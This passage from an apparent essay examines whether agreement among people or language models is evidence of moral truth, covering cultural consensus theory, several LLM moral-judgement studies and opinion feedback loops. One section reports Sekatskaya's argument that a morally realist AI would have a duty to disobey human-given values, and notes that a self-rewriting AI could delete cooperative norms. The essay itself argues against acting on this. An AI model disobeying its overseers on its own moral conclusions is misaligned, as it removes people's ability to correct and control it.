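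$$0.49 + \frac{0.51}{2} = 74.5\%$$

of the questions. With at least three informants, one can work backwards from the matches to how much each of them knows, and then weight their answers accordingly. In familiar subjects, four informants can be enough.

This works only if the informants share one culture, answer independently and are each about equally knowledgeable on every question in the set. If some informants systematically contradict others, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't apply, perhaps because the informants don't share the same knowledge.

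The theory recovers what Romney and colleagues call "the correct cultural response". *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method, likewise describes its results as "culturally appropriate or correct answers". Agreement settles the names of plants, because if the Aguaruna all use a certain name for a plant, that is its name in their language. A relativist could treat moral rules the same way and say that the answer key also lists the society's moral truths, while a realist would say it lists only what the society believes.

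A respondent's score also depends on whether the questions are about her neighbours' views or her own. An abolitionist in a slaveholding society could report exactly what her neighbours thought of slavery and score well, but she would score badly if asked for her own opinion, and the method would then give her other answers less weight too. This is reasonable when the aim is to describe the society. When the aim is to find out whether slavery is wrong, it gives less weight to the people whose dissent Sidgwick thought should make us doubt a principle.

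### A consensus of language models

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to moral judgements by language models. They took 42,501 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had GPT-4o mini write a neutral summary of each. Several models, including GPT-4o mini, then scored how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, according to each of five approaches: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. The hidden variable was whether the behaviour was "truly" acceptable under each approach, yes or no. The method estimated what scores each model tended to give when the true answer was yes and when it was no, and gave more influence to models whose scores clearly separated the two.

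The raters in the first experiment were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 13B, four models that are now old. Yuan and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the consensus by an F1 score, which is near 100 only if the model accepts nearly everything the consensus accepts and little else. GPT-4o mini scored 89 on justice, while Llama 2 scored 38 on deontology and 42 on utilitarianism. Each model's ratings had helped form the consensus, so these scores partly measure its agreement with itself. GPT-4o mini had also written the summaries, which may have raised its scores.

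Yuan and colleagues say that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and that they aim for "coherence over correctness". But they treat some systematic departures from the consensus as misunderstandings. They adjusted how Llama 2 represented the words for deontology and utilitarianism, the two approaches on which it did worst, so that its scores moved towards the consensus. Its F1 score rose from 38 to 59 on deontology and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism. They suggest that such an improvement shows that the consensus contains "coherent moral knowledge". It does show that the consensus has a pattern another model can learn, but a shared prejudice would have one too.

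Yuan and colleagues' test of robustness has a similar limit. They added a fake model that gave random scores of 0 or 1. A simple average followed the fake model closely, but the result of their method was largely unaffected. This is an advantage, but random errors are the easiest to detect because they don't match anyone else's. If all the models made the same errors, they would look reliable. When Yuan and colleagues used only four versions of Llama, which agreed poorly with each other, the same adjustment failed. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't create a consensus where there is none. That seems right, but models that do agree can still be wrong.

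### The same verdict for different reasons

Agreement between models and people is also hard to interpret. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts and reasons on 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test questions. Seven language models judged each case, as did three people from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

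The reasons matched less well. In one case, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth and says, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people said the excuse was irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model said it was morally wrong. This was typical of the cases about excuses, where the people chose "irrelevant" most often (38% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The people also mentioned promise-keeping much more than the models did.

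On the common-sense cases, Machidon and colleagues measured how much two judges' lists of relevant principles overlapped, with 1 meaning identical lists. The overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. People didn't agree much on reasons either, so judging by the 0.35 alone would exaggerate the gap between people and models. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

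Different reasons could make the agreement better evidence, as with Locke's three defenders of keeping one's word, but only if people and models reached their verdicts independently. They probably didn't, because the models learned from human writing, which contains many human verdicts. The difference in reasons matters more for new cases. Two people may both reject an excuse, one because it is irrelevant and the other because it is wicked, and then disagree about an excuse that is irrelevant but innocent.

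### Why another model adds so little

The three leading models agreed with one another on 91% of the cases, more often than people agreed with each other. Each model departed from the human majority about 11% of the time. If those departures had been unrelated, two models would have agreed on about 80% of the cases. The higher agreement rate implies that when one model departed from the majority, another did too roughly 60% of the time.

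Not all of these shared departures were errors, since a majority of three people can be wrong and the models right. Some cases are also harder than others. Passonneau and Carpenter found that human annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, which made their agreement look better than it was. But the figures don't look like those of independent judges, and overlapping training text is probably part of the reason. If the models share a source, counting a second or third one adds little evidence, as with the ten judges. Counting a model's verdict together with the verdicts of the people whose writing it learned from also partly counts those people twice.

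Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, found the same kind of uniformity in most of the subjects they examined, though not in ethics. They used cultural consensus theory to compare ten language models with World Values Survey respondents from ten countries. They asked the models to answer as if they came from each country, using six versions of the instructions. They then checked how often the models' consensus matched the human one, and whether the models agreed with each other more strongly than the people did.

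The table gives results for three of the twelve subjects. "Mixed" countries, such as Malaysia and Peru, have high ethnic diversity, and "uniform" ones, such as Japan and Greece, have low ethnic diversity.

| Subject | Questions on which the two consensuses matched, mixed / uniform | Strength of the models' consensus compared with the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | Stronger |
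| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | Stronger |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% / 50% | Weaker |

The result for science and technology is the most worrying. A researcher who had only the models' answers would see a firm consensus and might assume the country shared it, although that consensus was wrong more than half the time. On ethics, the models were more divided than the people, so models don't always agree strongly. But five of the ten models belonged to the Qwen family, and each model supplied six sets of answers, so the group was much less varied than sixty people would have been.

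### What agreement does license

A learning system can most safely treat agreement as evidence about the people who agree. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting what a population would judge from validly deriving a judgement from the principles of a moral theory. A program could do either without the other. It might correctly predict that most Americans find eating meat acceptable without being able to justify that view, or derive a conclusion from utilitarianism that hardly anyone accepts.

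Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often measure the first ability and report it as the second. Many tests use questionnaires about broad concerns such as care and fairness. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist all care about harm but can disagree about whether to cause a small harm to prevent a large one, so a high score on care shows only that a program gives weight to harm. Within those limits, a report of what people value is useful, and its accuracy depends on whom the researchers asked and what they asked, not on whether there are moral truths.

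Agreement can also support a moral claim, but only as far as the chance of a common source allows, and only given some view of what moral facts are. A program that isn't sure which view is right has to take all of them into account. Suppose it gives a 30% chance to the view that moral facts are facts about cooperation, on which nearly everyone would approve of a rule with a probability of 0.8 if the rule were true and 0.2 if it were false. Suppose it gives the other 70% to a view on which the probability is 0.8 either way. Supposing also that the rule is equally likely to be true on both views, near-universal approval then has a likelihood ratio of

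$$\frac{0.8}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 1.3$$

This raises the program's confidence in the rule from 50% to 56%. Its confidence would have reached 80% if the program had been certain of the first view. Reporting 80% without stating that assumption would omit most of the argument.

A third use of agreement does not depend on moral truth. When a decision affects many people, there is a case for following rules they share *because* they share them. Suppose a program helps a housing office decide who gets the next vacant flat. If the tenants all accept that families with small children should come first, following that rule respects their say in the decision and avoids a dispute. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central problem in giving AI systems values is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather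 than to identify the true ones.

A large majority is not enough to make an agreement fair. If 95% of the tenants agree never to give a flat to a foreigner, foreigners have no reason to accept the rule. This approach does rely on a moral commitment to fairness. But people can make that commitment, and even write it into a constitution, without first agreeing on whether it is objectively right, so someone who agrees with Mackie that there are no objective values could vote for it.

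The same agreement can support one of these uses better than another. That 96% of American adults have no moral objection to eating meat is good evidence of what Americans think, but only weak evidence that eating meat is permissible. It gives a canteen's ordering program a fair reason to keep meat on the menu as far as its customers are concerned, though the animals were not party to the agreement.

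### Whether a system could correct the consensus

Some philosophers would call this too modest for a very capable system. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers what would follow if moral truths were like mathematical ones. Humans, AIs and extraterrestrials who reasoned correctly would then all reach the same results. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would disagree with the values people had given it only where those values were mistaken, and in those cases it would have a duty to disobey.

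She says only that there would be "a decent chance" of agreement between people and AI, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions. She adds that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it. She also says agreement could arise without moral realism, since any social species might come to forbid killing members of its own group, and artificial agents might do the same if they had to cooperate. But she notes that an AI able to rewrite itself could delete such a norm once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

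The best reason to take her first possibility seriously is that majorities have been badly wrong. A program in Aristotle's Athens that learned only from what free citizens agreed on would have endorsed slavery, and we would have wanted it to notice the arguments against slavery. The renaming result doesn't rule out her first possibility, because it applies only to counting answers. A program that could find a contradiction in people's moral beliefs, or show that a popular rule rests on a factual mistake, would offer something a count can't.

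If a program concludes that a popular moral belief is false, it is hard to tell whether it has made a discovery or an error. People can check its facts and logic, but its moral premises will be as hard to check as anyone else's. A more capable system would be better at finding what follows from its premises, but it wouldn't necessarily have better premises, just as Darwin's bee could reason brilliantly from the premise that she had a duty to kill her brothers.

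Sekatskaya also expects such a system to reject any list of values that treats it as a mere tool. That may be right, but the system would benefit from this conclusion, so the conclusion deserves the same suspicion as slaveholders' view of slavery. For now, it makes more sense for a system to present its argument to people than to act on it against their wishes. If people with different interests examined the argument and changed their minds, their agreement would also be better evidence than the consensus it replaced.

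### People the sample leaves out

Any estimate of what people agree on depends on which people are sampled. Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas came from Reddit users, who are not typical of humanity. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that their five annotators don't represent other cultures, and that a majority verdict can hide a minority's reasons. Children, people who can't read and people not yet born are missing from nearly every data set.

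Weighting raters by reliability can make matters worse for people who *are* in the sample. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to one group and 10% to another, and the groups hold opposite views on 20 out of 100 questions. Everyone gives their own group's view 95% of the time. The method will treat the larger group's views as the right answers, so it will rate members of the larger group as right 95% of the time and members of the smaller group as right only 77% of the time, even though both groups are equally careful.

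The method weights each vote by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, which is about 2.9 for the larger group and 1.2 for the smaller one. Because it wrongly treats the minority's different moral view as carelessness, each minority vote counts for about 40% as much as a majority vote, and the minority is also outnumbered nine to one.

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* builds on a version of the theory that allows several answer keys instead of one. In the example, that version could find two groups with different views and score each person against their own group. This would describe the population much better, but it still wouldn't show which group was right, and it can't help people who weren't asked.

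### Systems that shape the opinions they measure

A system that gives moral advice may later learn from people who have followed that advice. Kierans and colleagues note that people increasingly ask language models for moral advice, and that users see them as comparable to expert ethicists. If enough people follow the advice, the system will find growing agreement with its own earlier advice.

Suppose 51% of a population holds some moral view. Each year, a popular system reports the majority view to everyone, and 10% of those who disagree with it change their minds. After ten years 83% hold the view, and after twenty years 94% do. If the view had started at 49%, it would have fallen to 6% after twenty years. The final figure therefore provides no more moral evidence than the original near-tie, even though it would look like a strong consensus in the last survey and the result of steady convergence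 across all twenty. The process resembles an information cascade, except that the system restarts it every year.

The study by Yuan and colleagues contains a small version of this loop. After adjusting Llama 2 towards the consensus, they put its new scores back into the calculation, which shifted the consensus slightly. They reported this plainly and it did no harm, but anyone who later treated the adjusted model as another judge in favour of the consensus would be counting the consensus twice.

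A system that people consult could reduce the problem by telling them how opinion is divided and what the main arguments are, instead of giving them the majority's answer. Researchers can record people's views before those people see any advice, and compare the results with surveys from before such systems existed, such as the earlier rounds of the World Values Survey. For moral questions that surveys have not yet covered, researchers would need to collect answers soon, while many people's views still owe little to these systems.
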